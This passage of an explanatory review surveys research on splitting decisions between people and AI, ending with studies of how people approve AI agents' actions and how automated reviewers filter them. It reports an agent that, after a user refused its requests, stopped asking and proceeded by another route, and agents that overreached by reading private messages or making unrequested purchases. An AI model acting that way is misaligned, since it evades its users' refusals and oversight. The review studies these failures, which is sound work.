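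The same issue arises when people choose which cases to hand over. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that books flights. If travellers never use it for business trips, because the right choice depends on their employer's rules, its designer can ignore business trips and improve it for holidays. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the best machine for a team can outperform the best standalone machine by an arbitrarily large margin, but that finding it is computationally hard in general. In their simulations, repeatedly retraining the machine on the cases people handed over often worked quite well, though it did not always find the best design.

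### Information that only people have

People may do better than the model on some cases only because it is crude or its designers had too little data, and a better model would remove that advantage. People have a more lasting advantage when they know something that is missing from the data, such as the yellow customer's new job. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for whether people have such information.

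Suppose 100 customers have identical account data, and 50 of them will pay. Any model has to give them all the same score, and the most accurate score is 50%. An agent who has spoken to the customers picks 50 as likely payers, and 35 of these pay, compared with 15 of the others. The agent evidently has information that no model could extract from the data. Predicting 70% for the agent's picks and 30% for the rest reduces the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.21. If 25 customers in each group had paid, the agent's opinion would not have improved the predictions.

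Real cases are rarely identical, so Alur and colleagues group cases that no model of a chosen type can usefully tell apart. They then check whether people's judgements still predict outcomes within each group. They applied this method to 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score, calculated from nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse, helps physicians decide whom to admit.

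The physicians admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% went on to need urgent treatment or have another outcome that would have justified admission. Their decisions were right 55% of the time, compared with 66% for a rule that admits everyone who scores above 2. Physicians would object to this comparison, since it counts an unnecessary admission as just as bad as sending home a patient in danger. They caught 99% of the patients who needed admission, compared with 97% for the rule. At most levels of the score, physicians were also more likely to admit those who were in danger than other patients with the same score, so they had useful information that the score did not include.

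The finding depends on the data and the type of model. Alur and colleagues tested small decision trees that used the nine facts and the score. A model that also used the physicians' notes might capture some of what the physicians had noticed. A hospital that adds new data to its model should repeat the test before assuming that its physicians still contribute something.

When people also see the machine's output, it matters how much of their information the machine already has. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define overlap as the share of the machine's evidence that the person also has. Two mediocre judges can be very useful together if their overlap is low. In the paper's example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and a machine each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them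 assesses the patient, a flag means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83%.

With high overlap, agreement means much less, but people may not realise this. An agent who sees three missed payments and then a score of 80% may treat the score as confirmation, although the score is high because of the same three payments. Amin and colleagues call this correlation neglect and calculate what it costs. They measure the strength of evidence by its precision, so that more precise evidence leaves a smaller error. Let a be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, b that of the person's own evidence and s that of the machine's. Write v for the overlap and T for a + b + s. The expected squared error is then 1 ÷ (a + b) for the person alone and 1 ÷ (a + s) for the machine alone. For a person who sees the machine's output and double-counts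 the shared evidence, it is

1 ÷ T + 2vs ÷ T².

Suppose that a, b and s all equal 1 and that the overlap is two thirds. The person and the machine each have an expected error of 0.50 alone. With the machine's advice, the person's expected error falls to 0.48, but it would fall to 0.45 if the person allowed correctly for the overlap. If the machine is half as precise, its advice raises the person's error to 0.51. In this example, advice produces complementarity only if the machine's precision is between about 0.67 and 1.11 times the person's. Below that range the person does better without the advice, and above it the machine does better alone. No machine produces complementarity if the overlap exceeds 75%, but even a weak machine helps if the overlap is below half.

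Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice as machines improve, but this depends on people continuing to double-count evidence. In the same model, a person who combined the evidence correctly would always do at least as well as the machine. The exact boundaries are only illustrative, because Amin and colleagues do not measure overlap in any workplace. Still, the practical suggestion that designers show agents which facts a score already includes, so that agents look for others, is sensible.

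### Reviewers who tire, react and economise

The deferral rule treats h as a fixed number, although people's error rates change during a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms at workshops. They correctly cleared 83% of healthy women early in the morning and 72% late in the morning. Mou and colleagues let h vary over time and have the machine defer less to a reviewer whose recent decisions have been poor. Their method outperformed a fixed rule in tests with simulated reviewers. But it needs feedback on recent decisions, which arrives slowly in debt collection.

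Deferring cases to reviewers can itself cause their accuracy to decline. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model reviewers who improve as they warm up and then get worse with each further case. Each review affects the accuracy of later ones, so the company can't consider each account separately. In the example of the 300 yellow accounts, suppose that agents err on 15% of the first 200 they review but on 40% of the next 100. If they review all 300, the company makes 97 errors in total. If they stop at 200 and leave the rest to the machine, it makes 92, so the last 100 reviews do harm even if they cost nothing. Zhang and colleagues took the general shape of their fatigue curves from psychology and tested the method only in simulation, so an employer would still have to find out where its own reviewers start to decline.

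According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), researchers mostly estimate deferral rules from records of past expert decisions, and have only recently added limits on workload. These records can mislead even if fatigue is not a problem. Records from before the sorting describe agents who saw a mix of easy and hard accounts, and those agents may perform differently on a full day of yellow ones.

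People also react to being told that a machine has deferred. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested 259 clinicians and found that those who were told this left more patients without treatment they needed than clinicians did with no AI involved. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), an experiment on wildlife conservation data, found that the wording of the handover changed people's accuracy. A hospital that measures h before installing the system may therefore get the wrong number, even if it uses the right cases.

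Reviewers' effort is also partly a choice. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models reviewers who can see the machine's answer and earn a bonus for being right. Checking the answer earns them more only if it is wrong. If the machine's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, a simple bonus has to be about ten times as large to make the same effort worthwhile. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the pay needed grows without limit as errors become rarer. They propose planting cases with deliberately wrong answers and paying reviewers a bonus for catching the errors. Triage also helps, because it concentrates reviewers where errors are common. In the example of the thousand accounts, the machine is wrong on 13% of all accounts but 35% of yellow ones, so an agent who checks only yellow accounts has more reason to stay alert.

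All of these models assign whole cases to a person or a machine. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divide up a single case instead. They used about 3,400 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A language model assessed ten aspects of each paper, such as its novelty and soundness, and a selection rule determined which aspects also needed a human assessment. With 20–30% of the human assessments, they could predict the final review scores about as well as with all of them. Those scores came from human reviewers, so the method reproduced the reviewers' verdicts, right or wrong. For a yellow account, the equivalent would be to ask an agent to find out one thing, such as whether the customer has a new job, and then let the machine choose the treatment instead of the agent.

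## Controlled experiments on people judging cases with an algorithm's advice

The deferral rule depends on how often people are wrong, and seeing the machine's score can change their error rate. Ordinary records are a poor guide to that rate because of selective labels, meaning that whether a case's outcome is recorded depends on the decision made. In an experiment, researchers can pick cases whose answers they already know, show the score to some people but not to others, and count each group's mistakes.

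### One curve for what people do with a score

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; last revised August 2026) summarises people's use of a machine's score in a single curve, V(x). The score, x, is a calibrated estimate of the chance that a statement is true, and V(x) is the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing x. V(x) includes the effects of any tendency to ignore the score, trust it too much or work less hard because of it, so a designer doesn't need to separate them.

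If the machine decides alone, it classifies a statement as true when x is above 50% and as false when x is below. It is then right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. At a score of 81% it is right 81% of the time, and at a score of 24% it is right 76% of the time. If errors in both directions cost the same, automation is the better choice wherever

V(x) < max{x, 1 − x}.

People who used the score well would never do worse than the machine alone, because they could copy its answer. Anyone who also knew something useful would do better.

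To estimate the curve, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 1,501 people in the United States in July 2024. Each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, aided by a score from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access. Participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance at another $20, and they saw the right answer after each statement.

People were right 73.5% of the time, and GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, but GPT-4o did better at scores below 33% or above 69%, and people did better in between. At a score of 57%, people were right about 64% of the time, seven points better than GPT-4o. They were right about 79% of the time at a score of 81% and about 73% of the time at a score of 24%, in both cases two or three points worse than GPT-4o.

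People lost accuracy at the extremes mainly because they were overconfident. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's tendency to give the machine too little weight would have added only 0.1. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the machine's score marked it as certainly true than when the score was 50%, but this reduced accuracy only slightly.

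The curve also shows how much to tell people. Suppose half the cases score 24% and half score 81%. People who see the exact scores are right 73% and 79% of the time, or 76% on average. If they knew only that the average score was about 52%, they would be right roughly 63% of the time. Exact scores are best whenever the curve is convex, meaning that it sags in the middle as this one does. The curve may have a different shape elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which a more precise AI made people so much less careful that they did better with a less precise one.

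### Five ways to divide the same work

In September 2024 the researchers tested five policies on 2,000 new participants. Each person judged eight statements under each policy. Under the two policies with automation, the machine judged the statements it was confident about and people judged the rest.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine decides confident cases, people the rest | The exact score | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
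| Machine decides confident cases, people the rest | Only that 57% of their statements are true | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything | One of three scores ("stoplight") | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything | The exact score | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything | Only that 65% of all statements are true | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The times are averages over all statements, with automated ones counted as zero. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the accuracy for the automated statements from the scores.

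Once the machine had decided the confident cases, showing people its scores for the rest raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and added four seconds per statement. V(x) is fairly flat in the middle, so people gain little from learning that a statement scored 45% rather than 60%. When people had to decide every case, seeing the scores raised accuracy by 3.5 points. An organisation that cannot automate any decisions, perhaps for legal reasons, therefore has much more to gain from showing its staff the scores than one that automates the confident cases.

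The best policy achieved complementarity, beating both the machine alone (73.3%) and people alone (68.9%), but nearly all of the benefit came from giving different cases to people and the machine. People who saw the exact score for every statement did about a percentage point worse than the machine alone.

The stoplight policy grouped scores into three bands, similar to red, yellow and green tiers, and showed people the average for the band (24%, 57% or 81%). People did as well with these averages as with exact scores, so an organisation may lose little by reporting tiers. But participants saw probabilities, not colours, and a red label might influence people more than "24%" does.

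Agarwal and colleagues used the first experiment to predict the result of each policy, and every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points. The largest error was for people with no scores, who did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the machine are also somewhat easier for people. The accuracy of these predictions matters for triage because the method assumes that V(x) stays the same whatever other cases people receive. But judging eight statements at a time is a weak test of that assumption for an agent who handles yellow accounts all day.

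The researchers also had a computer combine people's own probability estimates with the machine's. The combination was right 75.3% of the time, barely better than the best policy. Pooling may help more in diagnosis. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups that combined human and AI diagnoses beat either alone on more than 2,100 written cases, because people and AI made different mistakes. The gain from pooling depends on how much those mistakes differ.

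### The same people with a better machine

Agarwal and colleagues later estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026. They let Sol search the web and collected its scores for 5,000 of the statements. They didn't run a new experiment with people, but assumed that people would respond to a given score as they had before.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
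|---|---|---|
| Machine decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything after seeing its score | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases people decide under the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The best division beats full automation by more than two percentage points with GPT-4o, but by less than half a point with Sol. With Sol, people would still review about 139 of every 1,000 statements, but most of these are near the edge of the range in which people do better, so it makes little difference who decides them. The reviews would prevent about four errors, or roughly one for every 35 reviews, compared with about one for every 20 with GPT-4o.

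The second row of the table matters more for an organisation that requires a person to make every decision. With GPT-4o, that requirement would slightly improve accuracy. With Sol, it would reduce accuracy by more than three points, because people would override confident answers that were usually right. The estimate doesn't account for the possibility that people might learn to override Sol less after working with it for months.

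Sol is also probably better than these figures suggest. The researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database. If that sample is typical, Sol's real error rate is nearer 5% than 14%, though 20 cases are too few to be sure.

### Radiologists who know more than the machine

Radiologists often have information that a machine lacks, because the patient's history may not be in the data that trained it, whereas a fact-checker with a search engine has little information that a machine with web access could not also find. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. For each assessment, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's probabilities, the clinical history (the doctor's notes, vital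 signs and laboratory results), or both. The AI used only the X-ray. Most of the medical conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists.

The AI ranked cases better than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the panel's. They also took about 4% longer. The clinical history, however, brought their estimates 4% closer to the panel's. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, but they didn't combine it well with its probabilities.

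The average combines two opposite effects. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and got worse when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its full weight, and they treated it as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. The second mistake is the double-counting that Amin and colleagues modelled.

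Advice from the AI can be harmful if radiologists count the same evidence twice, and the data suggest that this happened. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it raised their estimates on average, although correct use of all the evidence would have lowered them. Giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself make advice harmful, because radiologists still move their estimates in the right direction, just not far enough.

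The researchers then calculated the best way to divide the cases for one group of findings, assuming that a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient. If a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost all the cases. If a missed finding costs enough, people should take part in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's output. Fact-checkers gained almost nothing from scores on the cases the machine left to them, and radiologists would often do better without such scores.

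The AI dates from 2019, so these results don't show where the line between people and machines should be today. The mistakes in combining evidence may last longer, because a better model can still examine the same X-ray as the radiologist. The mistakes also vary between radiologists, 48% of whom improved with the AI. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a later analysis by Yu and colleagues (2024) found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicts who will improve. Another, by Martin (2026), found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically.

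### Combining more than a hundred experiments

These two experiments fit a wider pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It covers 370 comparisons, each expressed in standard deviations so that measures such as accuracy and quality could be combined. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone, so there was no complementarity on average.

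Results differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. When people chose from a fixed set of options, person and algorithm together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27 standard deviations. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19. Only 34 comparisons involved creation, and that gain could be chance, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the loss on decisions. Triage mostly involves decisions, but an agent who writes a payment plan is creating something.

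The result also depends on whether people or the AI are better at the task alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's advice, while the AI alone reached 73%. For pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with advice, while the AI alone scored 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the machine. If so, people would make the poorest use of advice on tasks they are bad at, where they need it more.

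In more than 95% of the systems behind the average loss, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The meta-analysis therefore provides a lot of evidence about people deciding with AI input but very little about dividing work between people and machines, which helped most in the fact-checking experiment.

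The loss was not equally clear in every year. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction in the studies from 2022–23, which left open the possibility that newer systems would remove the problem. In October 2026 the same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, published an update limited to generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find and read the studies, and covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Almost none of the studies were in the earlier analysis, so this is good evidence that the pattern was not limited to older systems.

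The update also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Other features of those experiments may explain this association, but it is consistent with the results from fact-checking and radiology.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

The main rebuttal is that most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn how good the AI was. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

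When people received feedback, the combination of people and AI did slightly better than the better of the two alone (by 0.12 standard deviations), and without feedback it did slightly worse (by 0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger in studies where the AI explained its advice, ranging from a gain of 0.30 with feedback to a loss of 0.31 without it. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right. None of the studies varied feedback within the same experiment, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

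Feedback is unlikely to be enough, though the objection is reasonable. The fact-checkers saw the right answer after every statement and still did worse than the machine on the cases where its confidence was high. They might have improved over hundreds of statements. Collections agents have a harder time learning from feedback because they get it late and only on the option they chose.

### When accuracy is not the only aim

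This section has so far treated a good decision as a correct one, but a judge who sets bail also has to consider the defendant's liberty, and a government lender may accept some defaults to help people on low incomes. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether seeing a risk score changes how people weigh such aims. Their 2,140 online participants considered either defendants awaiting trial or applicants for government home-improvement loans. In each setting, some saw the score and others did not, and some estimated the risk while others made the decision. Green and Chen separated the two tasks because estimating a risk might make people pay more attention to it when deciding.

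In the loan setting, seeing the score lowered people's average estimate of an applicant's risk from 38.5% to 24.3% and made the estimates more accurate. Rejections stayed about the same, at 22% without the score and 23% with it, because people who saw the score were also more cautious. At a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of rejection was about 9% without the score and 19% with it. In simulations, better estimates alone cut rejections to 14.9%, but the extra caution raised them to 23.2%.

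In the bail setting, the score made participants respond more strongly to differences in risk, so they released more low-risk defendants and detained more high-risk ones. They detained fewer people overall, but the simulated gap in detention between Black and white defendants was 1.9 percentage points wider than it would have been if the score had only improved their risk estimates. Participants didn't seem to notice that they were giving risk more weight, and those who saw the score expressed less support for basing decisions on it.

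The bail result may have a simpler explanation. Green and Chen estimated how risky a defendant seemed by averaging other participants' answers. If a score makes people agree more about the risk, their decisions will follow the average more closely, even if they weigh risk as before. This cannot easily explain the loan result, because most applicants seemed fairly safe, so closer agreement should have reduced rejections.

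The participants were not judges or loan officers, so the size of the effect in a real office is unknown. But the concern applies to any organisation that gives staff a score and leaves the decision to them. The score appears only to inform staff, but it may make their decisions stricter without anyone having chosen a stricter policy. An accuracy test would not reveal this, because the estimates of risk did improve.

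### Overseers of discriminatory advice

Organisations often rely on people to catch unfair recommendations. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether people do so with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals chose whom to hire or lend to, with advice from an AI system. The researchers had programmed the system to be either fair or discriminatory, according to the Commission's description of the project.

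The professionals were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. When the AI was fair, their choices showed less gender bias, but some remained because they also acted on their own biases. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. The European Commission concludes that overseers need guidance on when to override the AI.

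The Commission's accounts differ in emphasis. The EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", whereas the EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they followed fair and unfair systems equally often. Both can be true if people followed each system at the same low rate. In that case, the problem is not simply that people obey machines. An overseer who pays little attention to the advice won't pass on all of its bias but also won't benefit much when it is fair. An overseer who shares the machine's bias has no reason to object to biased advice.

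### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to make people think before they accept a recommendation, an approach they call cognitive forcing. Their 199 online participants looked at meals and chose which ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer, some had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some got it only if they asked.

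Together, these designs made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also gave more help to people who enjoy demanding thought than to those who don't. In an office, staff might look for ways around a step they dislike. A 30-second wait on each of 400 pending transfers would also add more than three hours to an agent's day.

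Cognitive forcing is meant for people who accept too much advice. The fact-checkers accepted too little, and making them commit to an answer first might have made them more attached to it. An organisation should find out whether its staff accept too much or too little advice before it introduces cognitive forcing.

### What a known answer leaves out

Researchers need a right answer to score each decision, which limits the cases they can use. They also usually give people a fixed set of facts. In Green and Chen's loan setting, participants saw the same seven facts as the algorithm. In the bail setting, they saw only two more than the algorithm, race and gender. Participants therefore had almost no chance to use information the algorithm lacked. They could not, for example, phone a loan applicant and learn about a new job.

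An experiment of this kind can show that people misuse a score even when the task is simple, but not how much a professional adds by asking a question that isn't on the form. The radiology experiment comes closer, because the clinical history contained facts that the AI lacked. But the researchers supplied that history, and the radiologists could not examine the patient or ask for another test. Most of these experiments therefore test how people choose between options and include little of the fact-gathering that comes before the choice.

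Professionals may also make different mistakes from the public. The fact-checkers mostly had too much confidence in themselves, while the radiologists gave too little weight to the AI. Green and Chen defend the use of lay participants by citing research in which judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases. They propose such experiments as an early test, before an agency buys a system. This is a sensible way to find possible harms but a poor way to decide that caseworkers have nothing to add, especially since people and an algorithm did achieve complementarity in child-protection trials.

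An employer can estimate V(x) from its own decisions instead of borrowing the curve from an online experiment, if its staff already see calibrated scores and it later learns the outcomes. For example, it would count how often the agents' choices were right for yellow accounts with a score near 60%. The estimate would then include the effect of the agents' phone calls. Selective labels would still hide some outcomes, so the employer might have to deliberately treat a few accounts differently to observe them.

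## Experiments and user studies on approving the actions of AI agents

In the experiments described so far, people judged one case at a time. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task with many steps by operating other software. When someone tells it to book a trip or repair a program, it proposes dozens or hundreds of actions in a row, such as opening a file, running a command or sending a message. Nobody can consider all of them carefully, so a filter triages them, letting some run at once and holding the rest for a person to review.

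Using an AI agent also changes which step of the decision people keep. In collections, staff still choose what to do about a yellow account. An AI agent gathers the facts, develops the options and picks the next action. The person only commits to that action by pressing "approve", and has no step left if the filter lets it run without approval.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a filter for Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse. Everything else goes to a separate AI model, which allows or blocks it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within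 a sandbox, a restricted area where an agent can do limited damage. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, so users had to answer only three questions.

### How often people approve

Anthropic first reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Neither figure proves that people approve without looking, since most prompts concern harmless commands. Anthropic needed cases with a known right answer to test whether they do.

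In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, one approval prompt partway through each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while an automatic filter blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Researchers call this pattern approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

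The filter also blocked nearly everything that the testers refused. The 1,053 testers caught only six commands that it missed, so letting them veto commands that the filter allowed would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the tool and used these results to justify a new default, so the comparison deserves some caution. The testers had no projects of their own at risk. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others in more than tiredness. The filter did slightly worse in an earlier test, where it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what employees had wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

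A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, approval was automatic, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. Because the paper covers only failures, it can't show how often approval goes wrong, but it suggests that missing prompts are a bigger problem than uninformative ones.

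### Three ways to give permission

People who dislike answering prompts one by one could instead write rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August with 113 US residents who did not work in software. Each participant supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven overreached, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

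One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and left the other ten, including all seven that overreached, for participants to decide. The third group wrote a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve each action | Automatic sorting | Rules in advance |
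|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The rules blocked the least, mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which returned the decision to a prompt, where they usually approved the action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreaching actions and no necessary ones, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it. Participants didn't know which actions were coming, so "ask" may have seemed the careful choice.

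The approval rate of 66.8% somewhat exaggerates the difference. People who wrote "never" received no prompts in that category, so the prompts went to more permissive participants. This cannot explain the whole result, because 60% of all overreaching actions went ahead among people who wrote rules, compared with 40% among people who approved each action. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan could not test this, but participants reported a high sense of control under all three designs.

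Yan first assigned participants at random, then recruited more for the rules group only. Among the 94 participants from the random phase, the gap between rules and case-by-case approval was even larger, at 25 percentage points, though only 16 of them had written rules. The evidence that rules did worse than automatic sorting is weaker, because that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

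Yan counted an action as overreach if it went beyond the assigned task, whether or not the participant wanted it, so the category could include actions that some travellers might welcome, such as buying a lounge pass nobody had asked for. But participants in the rules group also approved overreaching actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They received prompts for 56 such actions and approved 24.

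The automatic sorting removed most of the harmless prompts and sent every overreaching action to people for review, yet they approved nearly half of those actions. Good triage therefore did not noticeably improve their judgement. Participants spent only about 11 minutes on the study on average, so it provides little evidence about whether a shorter queue helps someone who has been approving actions all day.

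### Why people click through

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Many treated approval as a delay in work they had delegated to save time. One complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Another, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, planned to read nothing and only test the result.

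A third of respondents also said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Others relaxed because the agent worked in a sandbox, which is sensible if the sandbox is secure. People therefore approve requests without much scrutiny partly because they are tired or rushed and partly because they have judged the risk to be low, and the approval looks the same in either case. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues warn against software that learns a user's preferences from repeated approvals.

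About 48% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. About 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These are self-reports from volunteers, and there is some reason to doubt them because Anthropic's testers mostly approved even clearly dangerous commands.

After one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests for approval, the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route was consistent with those refusals. A person who refuses a command may object only to that command or to the whole approach, and a simple "deny" button doesn't let them specify which.

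### How more review can let more through

If reviewers tire, each prompt takes up their time and also makes them less reliable on later prompts. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this for agents, using the same idea of fatigue as the deferral models. A simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, called its capacity. Its reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is 50% reliable at the 50th review and 20% reliable from the 65th.

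Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an agent proposes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous. The filter ranks all 100 by risk, sends the riskiest to this reviewer and lets the rest run. The dangerous actions are spread evenly through the reviewer's queue.

| Actions sent for review | Dangerous ones among them | Missed by the reviewer | Run without review | Total that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
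| 20 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.4 | 0 | 4.4 |

A reviewer who checks 100 actions instead of 40 sees two additional dangerous ones, along with 58 harmless ones that use up attention. The reviewer then misses more of the dangerous actions than the filter would have let through.

This result depends on the filter being informative, as well as on reviewer fatigue. If the filter chose 40 actions at random, only four of them would be dangerous and about 6.2 dangerous actions would get through in total, so reviewing all 100 would be safer. Having reviewers check fewer actions therefore doesn't improve safety at an organisation with a poor filter unless it improves the filter first.

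In Turan's simulation, which used 125 deliberately difficult coding actions, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 did best when the filter sent 64% of actions for review. At that rate, 42% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw everything. With a capacity of 50, the best rate was 72%. The simulation involved no human reviewers, and Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve instead of measuring it. About two thirds of the actions counted as dangerous, far more than in ordinary use.

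The most doubtful assumption is that a fresh reviewer is perfect. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. If the reviewer in the invented example did no better, at least 8.6 of the ten dangerous actions would get through with 40 reviews, and a shorter queue would not fix this. Yan's participants refused about 60% of overreaching actions when they decided on every action, but their job was easier. They read plain-language descriptions, and more than a third of the actions deserved refusal, whereas Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous command among many routine ones.

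### Showing what an action will do

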